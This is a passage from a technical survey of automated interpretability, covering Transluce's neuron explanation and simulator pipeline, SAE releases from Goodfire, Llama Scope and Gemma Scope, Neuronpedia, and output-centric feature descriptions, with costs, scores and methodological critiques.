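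Choi and colleagues also tried other prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. The token–number pairs from GPT-Explain scored lower than marked text. Lee and colleagues had found the same with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4. Chain-of-thought reasoning and additional worked examples also lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the candidates less varied. But additional examples lowered the score even when GPT-4o-mini wrote only one candidate, which a lack of variety cannot explain.

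### Training the simulator

With 25 candidates for each direction of each neuron, the simulator had to score about 23 million explanations. Prompting a model to do this was too slow, because the task requires a large model and OpenAI's layout makes the prompt long. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples of this task. The fine-tuned simulator receives an explanation followed by ordinary text. At each token, it predicts the activation on the 0-to-10 scale instead of the next token.

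Ideally, the training data would pair accurate explanations with true activations, but the system was being built to produce those explanations. Choi and colleagues therefore trained the simulator in two stages. They trained a first version on about 105,000 pairs from 2,109 neurons, each pairing a test excerpt with a randomly chosen candidate explanation, regardless of quality. This version then ranked the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers trained the final simulator on the top-ranked candidate for each.

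To compute a candidate's simulation score, the final simulator predicts activations on the 20 top excerpts from the second part of the text and on five random ones. OpenAI used five of each, so random text makes up a fifth of Transluce's test and half of OpenAI's. According to Transluce's code guide, *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the simulator must divide text into the same tokens as the target model. Most other target models would therefore need a newly trained simulator.

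### Which model wrote the released explanations

A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote the released explanations, though Feldhus and Kopf list the explainer model simply as GPT-4o-mini. To train it, Choi and colleagues first had ordinary GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate explanations for each direction of 2,000 random neurons. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the highest-scoring candidate directly from the exemplars, a technique called distillation. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron, and the one with the highest simulation score went into the database. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the number of candidates as 20, but Choi and colleagues report 25.

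Choi and colleagues later repeated the distillation with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training it on the released explanations of 8,000 neurons. The resulting explainer scored slightly higher than fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They still used GPT-4o-mini for the database because OpenAI's servers could produce the explanations faster than their own GPUs.

This may be why descriptions of the system differ. Steinhardt, one of Choi's co-authors, describes the pipeline as "consisting of 8B-parameter open-weight models" in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, the abstract of a December 2024 talk. That is true of the models Transluce offers for download, *llama_8b_explainer* and *llama_8b_simulator*, but not of the model behind the database. A researcher who runs the downloadable explainer may therefore get explanations that differ from the published ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*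 (2025) reports training Llama 3.1 8B to explain its own features.

### The gain from more candidates

The best score rises with the number of candidates $k$, quickly at first and then more slowly. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law to the average best scores of ordinary GPT-4o-mini for up to 25 candidates, and it accurately predicted the scores for 26 to 50. A power law that levels off has the form

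$$S(k) = S_\infty - b\,k^{-c}$$

where $S_\infty$ is the ceiling. With the invented values $S_\infty = 0.70$, $b = 0.30$ and $c = 0.5$, one candidate would score 0.40, four would score 0.55, and 25 would score 0.64. Going from 25 to 100 candidates would add only 0.03.

Ordinary GPT-4o-mini needs about 150 candidate explanations to match the score that the fine-tuned version reaches with 50. Fine-tuning also raises the fitted maximum score. The second distillation, into Llama, added a much smaller gain.

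The only prompted explainer model Choi and colleagues tested in these comparisons was GPT-4o-mini, so their results don't show whether a stronger model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, would do as well without fine-tuning. *NeuronScope* (2026) objects that choosing the best of $k$ explanations gives the explainer model no feedback from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's revision step did provide some feedback.

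### Comparison with human explanations

For the comparison with people, four experts each explained a few neurons. The expert with the highest simulation scores, one of the authors, then spent six hours using the same exemplars to explain 100 random neurons. This expert could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three explanations per neuron on average.

For each neuron, Choi and colleagues selected the best human explanation and the best of the 25 machine explanations, then scored both on the third part of the text, which they had not used for the selection. Because they had trained the simulator on explanations much like the machine's, they also scored both sets with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which they prompted using OpenAI's method and did not fine-tune.

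| Simulator | Machine | Human | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences in the averages are statistically significant. The machine's lead is about 11% of the human score with either simulator, so the fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. But the machine had 25 attempts and the annotator about three. The result therefore shows that the whole system, including the selection, can match a skilled person on this score, but not that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini writes better explanations given the same number of attempts.

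In this comparison, the choice of simulator affected the score more than the source of the explanations did. Switching from human to machine explanations raised the average by 0.06, while switching from the prompted simulator to the fine-tuned one raised the machine explanations' score by 0.23.

Transluce's scores are higher than OpenAI's but not directly comparable with them. OpenAI's most common scores in each layer of GPT-2 XL were mostly near 0, while Transluce's are near or above 0.5. Transluce's average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises, whereas OpenAI's fell with depth. Choi and colleagues changed the target model, the text, the mix of test excerpts and the simulator, and they also explained each direction separately, so the higher scores can't be credited to the trained explainer model alone.

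### Selecting and scoring with the same simulator

Using the same simulator to choose the best explanation and to score it can overstate the result in two ways. First, the chosen explanation may have scored highest by luck. Suppose 25 explanations are equally good and would all score 0.50 on unlimited text, but the choice of test excerpts adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 25 will score about 0.60 on average, but the same explanation will average 0.50 on new excerpts.

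Held-out text corrects for this. For 100 random neurons, Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 explanations on the second part of the text and scored it again on the third. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average and were highly correlated, so luck accounts for little of the reported quality. All the other scores in their study, except those in the human comparison, come from the text used to select the explanations. The researchers gave as their reason that testing every neuron would take an estimated 116 GPU hours. At the price they paid for simulation, that would have cost about $210, or 1% of what the database cost.

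The second problem is that the simulator may give explanations high scores for the wrong reasons, and held-out text does not help with this. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach the simulator patterns that people could not follow. For instance, GPT-4o-mini might often write "technical terms" when the active tokens are brackets in computer code. A simulator trained on such pairs could learn to predict activity on brackets whenever an explanation says "technical terms". The explanation would score well on new text of the same kind but would still mislead a human reader.

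Testing with a different simulator is the better safeguard. The machine explanations kept their lead under the prompted Llama 3.1 70B, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. But that model had no part in the selection, so the result doesn't show whether it would have chosen the same explanations. Human judges, whom OpenAI had used for a similar check, would be a stronger test. The benchmark in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* includes neurons from the same target model but leaves out Transluce's explanations, so it doesn't provide an independent check either.

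### Cost

Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 for the explanations and $5,174 for the simulations, a total of about $0.046 per neuron. This excludes the search for exemplars, which took about 64 hours on two GPUs.

Each neuron has 50 candidate explanations, 25 for each direction, so writing and scoring one candidate cost about $0.0009. EleutherAI's estimate for GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 works out to almost the same amount. Transluce's system is therefore not especially cheap per explanation, but the cost is low enough that it can produce many and discard most of them. Simulation, the main expense in earlier methods, made up only a quarter of the total.

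### The case for neurons

By October 2024, most new work on automated explanations had moved to SAE features. Transluce's method also works for SAE features, but Choi and colleagues chose neurons, partly because finding them doesn't require training an SAE and partly because they found neuron explanations useful in practice. Their interface, Monitor, lets users search for neurons by explanation, group them and steer the model with them. According to Steinhardt, Transluce used it to investigate why language models often claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

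Using neurons avoids having to train SAEs, although this advantage disappears if someone else has already released SAEs for the target model. The evidence that neurons are good enough is weaker, because it comes from pilot use of the interface rather than a comparison with SAE features. The pilots also showed that explanations need to be more precise. A user who steers a neuron has to know which related texts do not activate it, and a test with five random excerpts provides little information about that.

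Paulo and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in the base version of the same model, and their explanations of its neurons did barely better than random ones. The apparent conflict with Transluce's average of 0.61 may come from differences between the tests. Paulo and colleagues drew test excerpts from all levels of activation, while four fifths of Transluce's are top excerpts for one direction of the neuron. Both results could be right if the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly often share a theme and those that activate it more weakly don't.

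Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the top range, to which the explanation may not apply. Monitor's groups of neurons are another source of uncertainty. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning that relies on Transluce's explanations, points out that a language model writes each group's title and that nobody tests these titles against the neurons' activations.

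Choi and colleagues also argue that examining neurons may help find errors in the target model. Using Monitor, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, which could point to such errors if superposition is the cause. This is plausible, but the neurons' explanations may simply be too narrow. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to show that the unexpected activation contributes to a wrong answer, for example by suppressing it and checking whether the answer improves.

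Arora and colleagues, also at Transluce, later found that small sets of neurons can account for some of the model's behaviour about as well as equally small sets of SAE features, though they did not test how well either can be explained. When they traced how the model connects Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful explanations. Transluce's next pipeline, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups such neurons and writes an explanation for each group.

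## Goodfire, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

Transluce chose neurons partly because explaining them does not require training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first. By the time Transluce published, other groups had begun to release SAEs for anyone to download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) released more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models. The work used over a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3 and more than 20 million gigabytes of stored activations, so few academic groups could have done it.

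In September the San Francisco start-up Goodfire released a chat interface built on an SAE for Meta's Llama 3 8B and published a technical account, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. *Llama Scope* (2024), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, followed in October. In December *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) extended Goodfire's work to a much larger target model.

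A downloaded SAE contains thousands of numbered features, without descriptions of what each one responds to. Explanations let users find the features they want.

| Release | Target model | Location of the SAEs | Explainer model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, preview | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 19 | Claude, version not given | Pick out the activating text among distractors |
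| McGrath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 50 | Not given | No explanation scores published |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's rating from 1 to 5 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemini Flash, for a sample | Simulation |

### Goodfire's preview

Goodfire trained its SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Transluce also used. Goodfire kept the older SAE design, which penalizes the sum of the activations. It was concerned that some features in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are active very often, and investigating this would have delayed the release.

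SAEs trained on web text also learned interesting features, but these transferred less well to chat. Web text lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, and Goodfire suspects that many of the features that shape a reply, such as those affecting its style, are active on these tokens. Mixing chat with web text produced more varied features, but many more of them were rarely or never active, and the features seemed less suitable for steering (changing a feature's activation by hand).

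Claude wrote an explanation for every feature that was ever active, using examples from the whole range of activation. It did well on many features but often failed on the most influential ones, which tend to be active on special tokens and punctuation. Claude typically explained these features as representing the token itself and missed the information they store about the preceding text. OpenAI's full-stop neuron posed a similar difficulty. Goodfire proposed also showing the explainer model what happens when a feature is strengthened or removed.

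### Scoring with distractors

Goodfire scored each explanation by having a scorer use it to tell a text that activates the feature from a distractor that does not. The score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0.5. In EleutherAI's detection test, the scorer gives each excerpt a yes or a no. Because Goodfire's scorer compares two texts instead, its score is closer to the AUROC that EleutherAI used for surprisal and embedding than to a detection score.

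Goodfire notes that this test only weakly penalises polysemantic features. Suppose 70% of the texts that activate a feature are pirate speech and 30% are tax forms, but the explanation mentions only pirates. The scorer gets the pirate texts right and guesses on the tax forms, so the explanation still gets a high score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 despite leaving out the tax forms.

Goodfire also ran a harder test, with distractors drawn from similar features. For each feature, it used an embedding model to find the ten features whose explanations were closest in meaning. A language model then received the explanation, one text that activates the feature and three distractors, and had to pick the right text. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature, and random guessing would score 0.25. If the neighbours of "pirate speech" are "nautical terms" and "archaic English", a vague explanation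 will often fail. The polysemantic feature would also do worse than before, scoring at most about 0.7, because a distractor about ships fits "pirate speech" better than a tax form does.

Goodfire concluded that its explanations distinguish even similar features, but it published the results only as a chart. Two months earlier, EleutherAI's explanations had dropped to about chance on a comparable test. The tests use different methods to choose similar features, so Goodfire's better result does not show that its explanations, which Claude wrote, were more precise.

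### Explanations as a guide to steering

Users of the preview could steer Llama 3 8B through the SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector $x$ imperfectly, and Goodfire adds the reconstruction error back after changing a feature, so that whatever the SAE missed stays as it was. Because the decoder is linear, changing the activation of feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $\tilde f_i$ then amounts to

$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde f_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

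where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The new value can be anything from the feature's highest recorded activation to the negative of that value. An SAE never produces negative activations itself, but setting one by hand can suppress a behaviour.

The interface also suggested which features to change. For a token in the model's reply, it took the token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of all tokens, and calculated how sensitive this difference was to each feature's activation. It then summed these sensitivities over all positions in the text and listed the top features with their explanations.

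The ranking therefore depends on a feature's effect on the output, while the explanation describes the text that activates it, so an accurate explanation can still mislead a user about what steering will do. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire guesses that the ineffective features are spread over several layers, and that an SAE at layer 19 captures only part of each. The SAE also learned near-duplicates of many features. Strengthening one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several.

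The Llama 3.3 70B release added a feature map that users could browse and a function called AutoSteer, which finds features for a desired behaviour and sets their strengths. McGrath and colleagues point out that steering depends on good explanations, because people use the explanations to choose features.

They tested a feature for talking like a pirate by asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy and strengthening the feature by different amounts. At a strength of 0.4 the reply contained a few pirate expressions, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 the reply got the galaxy's size wrong, and at 1 it got many facts wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude still rated the reply highly because it had been asked to judge only coherence and style. An explanation or an automatic rating can be right about a feature's main effect and still miss serious side effects.

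### Undisclosed details and later products

Goodfire did not say which version of Claude it used for the preview. For Llama 3.3 70B, McGrath and colleagues do not name an explainer model or report explanation scores. They describe their method as broadly consistent with the earlier one, so Claude probably wrote those explanations too.

Goodfire also removed about 30% of the features of its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B before making the rest available through its API. Some of the removed features were harmful, mostly ones for graphic descriptions of crimes, and others were never active. There are no separate figures for the two groups, so outsiders can't tell how much of either model's behaviour was missing from the public list.

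Goodfire released the weights of both SAEs on 10 January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 91 active features per token in the smaller model and 121 in the larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how well the features steered the models. The announcement gives no scores for the explanations and does not list them among the released materials. Goodfire later released two more SAEs, for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

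By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both its SAE demo and its API. That month it described a "model design environment" as its main product, and at the end of April it launched Silico. According to MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026), Silico lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers Silico on request and describes an agent that plans and runs experiments, an idea Goodfire had raised in its 2024 preview. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the price as $1,000 a month. Silico therefore doesn't replace the open list of explained features that Goodfire withdrew.

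### Llama Scope

Goodfire's SAEs each cover a single layer, which is enough for steering. Researchers need SAEs at many places in the same model to follow a computation from layer to layer. *Llama Scope* provides 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, eight for each of its 32 layers, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features.

GPT-4o received the 20 contexts in which a feature was most active, wrote an explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The OpenMOSS team rated only 768 features this way and found about 10% of them uninterpretable. If the sample was random, the margin of error on that figure is about two percentage points. Users have no such rating for almost all of the millions of features released.

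The ratings are also lenient. They cannot detect when an explanation is too broad, a limitation they share with Templeton and colleagues' specificity ratings, and they leave out weak activations, which the specificity ratings include.

### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope covers the feed-forward output, the attention output and the residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 27B model, it has SAEs at three layers. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and a million features, and together they have more than 30 million. Most locations have SAEs of two sizes, but layer 20 of the 9B model has seven sizes, which together contain about 2.1 million features. Many of these must overlap, because a single feature in a small SAE often appears as several more specialised ones in a larger SAE. Each of them needs its own explanation.

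All of them are JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Training penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations, so it does not shrink strong activations.

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the SAEs on the base models. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on that model. This may still be compatible with Goodfire's experience with chat, because the main test covered the text of the model's replies, while Goodfire was concerned with the special tokens around them. A feature can also matter for steering without much affecting average prediction.

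Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its features. They published sparsity and reconstruction figures for every SAE but did not score explanations for the release as a whole. Instead, they reproduced the results of a smaller study from July 2024. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, detection scores for 30 million features would have cost about $176,000 with Llama 3.1 70B.

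### The JumpReLU study

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared JumpReLU SAEs with TopK and Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on activations from layer 9, 20 or 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator, as OpenAI had used GPT-4, and gave it excerpts that activated a feature to different degrees. They calculated the simulation score for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, less than 1% of each SAE's features.

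Their test used the same excerpts as the explanation. Gemini Flash did not have the true activations when it made its predictions, but an explanation that only listed the active words in those excerpts could still score very well. For example, if a feature's exemplars happened to contain "harbour", "invoice" and "Tuesday", the explanation "the words *harbour*, *invoice* and *Tuesday*" would get a high score but be useless on new text. The scores are therefore likely to be higher than they would be on held-out excerpts, and are not directly comparable with OpenAI's or Transluce's.

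Comparisons within the study are safer, because all three kinds of SAE had the same advantage. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly better on average than Gated ones, but the differences between designs were small compared with the variation between features. Scores were lowest at layer 20, the middle of the three layers. Transluce likewise found that scores in Llama 3.1 8B fell and then rose across the layers.

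As a baseline, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also explained the features of an SAE with random weights. Its scores were much lower than those of the trained SAEs but still clearly above zero on average. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has learned anything, although the gap suggests that most of the trained SAEs' scores reflect training.

Five people rated features from 81 of the SAEs without knowing which of the three designs each came from. They saw examples from the full range of activation and judged whether the feature mostly had a single meaning, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The three designs had similar results, but 135 ratings per design could be too few to detect a difference of several percentage points.

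### Several explanations for one feature

Neuronpedia stores features from many SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It shows the text that activates each feature and generates explanations with whichever explainer model its staff or users choose. Lieberum and colleagues launched Gemma Scope with a demonstration on the site. Researchers have since used features from these SAEs to test explanations based on the features' effects on the output, and others have tested agents on Gemma Scope.

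In November 2025 Neuronpedia refreshed many of its Gemma Scope explanations. It used a new prompt, the "General Explainer", designed for models that reason before they answer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The refresh covered SAEs on the residual stream:

| Target model | Features per SAE | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
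| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,000 and 131,000 | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (new to the site) | 131,000 | 10, 22, 34 |

These SAEs have about 1.6 million features, excluding the 27B model, so the refresh covered at most about 5% of Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia did not report whether the new explanations score better than the old ones. Because of the refresh, two studies of the same Gemma feature may have used different explanations, and a study that cites only "Gemma Scope" does not identify which one it used.

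The same update added Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, with new explanations. Neuronpedia's explanation for feature 65,234, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Flash), is "mapping". This could mean drawing maps, matching items in two lists, or a function in computer code. Its explanation for feature 33,536, "measurement and version updates", joins two apparently unrelated subjects.

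Some features of this SAE have no explanation. For feature 44,478, for example, Neuronpedia instead offers a button that generates one with Claude Haiku 4.5. The SAE's exemplars come from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. With 121 active features per token and probably 65,536 features in total, an average feature would be active on about 2,400 of those tokens. But a feature that is active once in a million tokens would have only one or two exemplars, too few for any explainer model to find a pattern.

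Neuronpedia's range of target models has grown quickly. In 2026 it lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, several generations of Alibaba's Qwen, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4. All have openly available weights, which researchers need to train an SAE. Many of the SAEs come from individual researchers, such as David Chanin's for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3. Google supplied Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its Gemma Scope release, which includes transcoders as well as SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as covering every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

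Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions on the site in two ways. They can compare a query with the explanations, but this can miss a relevant feature whose explanation is wrong, vague or absent. They can also run text they choose through the target model and list the features that are most active on it. This second search doesn't need explanations, but users still have to work out what each feature means.

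## Output-centric explanations

An explanation of what activates a feature can be a poor predictor of what steering with that feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well explanations capture both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output, and gave the explainer model evidence about both.

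One example is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about finance and business competition. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. Only the two observations together suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

### Three sources of evidence

GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations from three kinds of evidence. The first, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call MaxAct, is the usual set of examples that activate a feature most strongly. For SAE features, they took the MaxAct explanations from Neuronpedia, after checking on 1,080 features that explanations they generated themselves did about equally well.

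The second, VocabProj, uses the target model's unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies it by the final residual-stream vector to get every token's logit. VocabProj puts the feature's direction $d_i$ through the same step:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step. The explainer model receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest.

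Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions and the feature's direction were (2, 0, −2). Without its learned weights, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 0, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.63, which gives (1.22, 0, −1.22).

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Value in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 0.5, −1) | 2.4 |
| battle | (0.8, −0.2, −0.6) | 1.7 |
| tea | (0.1, 1, 0.1) | 0 |
| peace | (−0.9, 0.3, 0.7) | −2.0 |

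The feature promotes "war" and "battle" and suppresses "peace". VocabProj requires no text, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the feature's signal.

TokenChange, the third source, includes those layers. It runs 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens through the target model, then runs them again with the feature held at a high activation. It averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and gives the explainer model the 20 tokens with the largest average increase and the 20 with the largest average decrease.

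### The cost of each method

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that MaxAct takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. By these estimates, MaxAct takes about 140 times as many operations as VocabProj and about 390 times as many as TokenChange. They based the MaxAct estimate on 25,000 excerpts of 128 tokens, the sample that Neuronpedia uses.

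The published compute figure for TokenChange looks far too low. MaxAct gets the activations of every feature from a single run of 3.2 million tokens, while TokenChange has to strengthen each feature separately, using 1,024 tokens per feature. At MaxAct's compute per token, the published figure covers only about 8,000 tokens, or eight features. On this count, TokenChange takes more compute than MaxAct beyond about 3,100 features, fewer than a single Gemma Scope SAE contains, although running only the layers after the feature would save some of it. VocabProj's compute advantage is unaffected.

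None of these figures includes the cost of running the explainer model, which every method needs. That was the largest cost in Transluce's system, so a cheaper search for evidence may not reduce the total by much.

### One test for inputs and one for outputs

The input test resembles SASC's. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads an explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The target model processes all ten, and each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The explanation passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five.

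This test is lenient. If the activations are 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0 on the first five sentences and 0 on all the others, the explanation passes because of one sentence. An explanation that is much too broad can also pass.

For the output test, the researchers have the target model continue three openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while they hold the feature at a fixed activation. They use two positive and two negative values for each opening, which makes 12 texts. As in EleutherAI's intervention scoring, they choose the values so that the model's next-token probabilities shift by a set amount. They produce two more sets of 12 texts by steering two random features. GPT-4o-mini reads the explanation and all three sets and picks the set that fits best, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

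For a feature explained as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the steered texts included a public health emergency and "an invasion of worms in my barn". The six texts steered with negative values had no obvious connection with the explanation. If that is typical, half of the texts the judge reads are noise, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy. Stronger steering gave similar results on 800 features, but the texts began to break down into repeated words.

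GPT-4o-mini judged explanations that it had mostly written itself. To check its judgments, three graduate students did the same task for 100 features. By a standard statistical test, GPT-4o-mini was an acceptable substitute for them. It did better than the students because people find it hard to notice a slight shift of topic across 36 short texts.

### Results for SAE features

The SAE features came from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, Llama Scope for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 40 features from each layer of each SAE. The last two columns cover explanations that use all three sources. For "one prompt", GPT-4o-mini wrote a single explanation from all the evidence together. For "joined", the explanation consists of the three finished explanations placed one after another. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed the input test, with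 margins of error of up to about three points.

| Target model and SAE location | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All, one prompt | All, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 57 | 50 | 45 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 50 | 21 | 22 | 56 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30 | 18 | 21 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56 | 20 | 25 | 63 | 39 |
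| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44 | 24 | 25 | 60 | 42 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 40 | 6 | 6 | 50 | 24 |

These are the percentages for the output test:

| Target model and SAE location | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All, one prompt | All, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49 | 57 | 55 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 35 | 37 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 72 | 64 | 72 | 71 | 75 |
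| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 50 | 48 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44 | 43 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 34 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct is better on inputs and that VocabProj and TokenChange are better on outputs, across all models and feature types. The input result holds throughout, but the output result varies by model. VocabProj and TokenChange are clearly better on outputs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but in Llama's residual stream MaxAct beats VocabProj by eight points and ties with TokenChange. In GPT-2 small the differences are mostly within the margin of error, and for its feed-forward SAE every method scores close to chance.

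They also suggest that VocabProj and TokenChange can often replace MaxAct, because the two methods do only slightly worse on inputs. Their example is Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, where GPT-4o-mini scored 53% with both kinds of token list and 57% with exemplars. The gap is larger for every other SAE in the table. For Gemma's feed-forward features, the score with both token lists was 24%, less than half the score with exemplars.

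The case for combining the sources is much stronger. A single explanation written from all the evidence beat MaxAct on inputs by 5 to 16 points for every SAE, and did about as well or better on outputs. Joining the three explanations usually gave the best output scores but lower input scores. This is probably because the judge can match steered text to any of the three parts, whereas Gemini may write its test sentences about a part that describes only the output. Asking a language model to summarise the three explanations gave worse results than either method.

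Features from feed-forward SAEs had lower output scores than those from the residual stream in all three target models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their features harder to steer with. VocabProj's output scores were poor in early layers and improved with depth, as expected of a method that skips all the layers between the feature and the output.

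Six graduate students also rated explanations of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They preferred MaxAct on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the combined explanation on both. The input ratings may favour MaxAct, because the students judged its explanations against the same exemplars that GPT-4o-mini had used to write them.

### Results for neurons

The only neurons in the study are 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer. Transluce had already explained this model's neurons, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues could include Transluce's explanations, which they call MaxAct++.

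| Explanation | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 86% | 37% |
| MaxAct++ (Transluce) | 90% | 39% |
| VocabProj | 71% | 46% |
| TokenChange | 74% | 44% |

The explanations written from exemplars were only slightly better than guessing on outputs. Transluce's selection by simulation score improved the result on inputs but made no clear difference on outputs, so choosing explanations by how well they predict activations seems to do little for a user who wants to steer the model. Combining the sources had helped for SAE features but did not help here, and VocabProj alone had the highest output score.

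Neurons have much higher input scores than SAE features, but this doesn't show that they are easier to explain. A neuron nearly always has some nonzero activation, so even a random explanation should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure, which is how VocabProj could score 6% on GPT-2 small, far below 50%. It is therefore not safe to compare neurons with SAE features on the input test, though it is safe to compare methods within one row of the tables.

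### Reviving inactive features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma Scope SAEs are dead, meaning they were never active in the sample. MaxAct cannot explain these features, but VocabProj and TokenChange can, and their explanations can be used to guess what text might activate them.

The researchers took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data, half from feed-forward layers and half from the residual stream. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences to fit the explanations, and the researchers made another 1,450 prompts by randomly combining the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found. Of the 1,850 features, 576 (31%) activated on at least one prompt. Of these, 491 were in the residual stream and 85 in the feed-forward layers.

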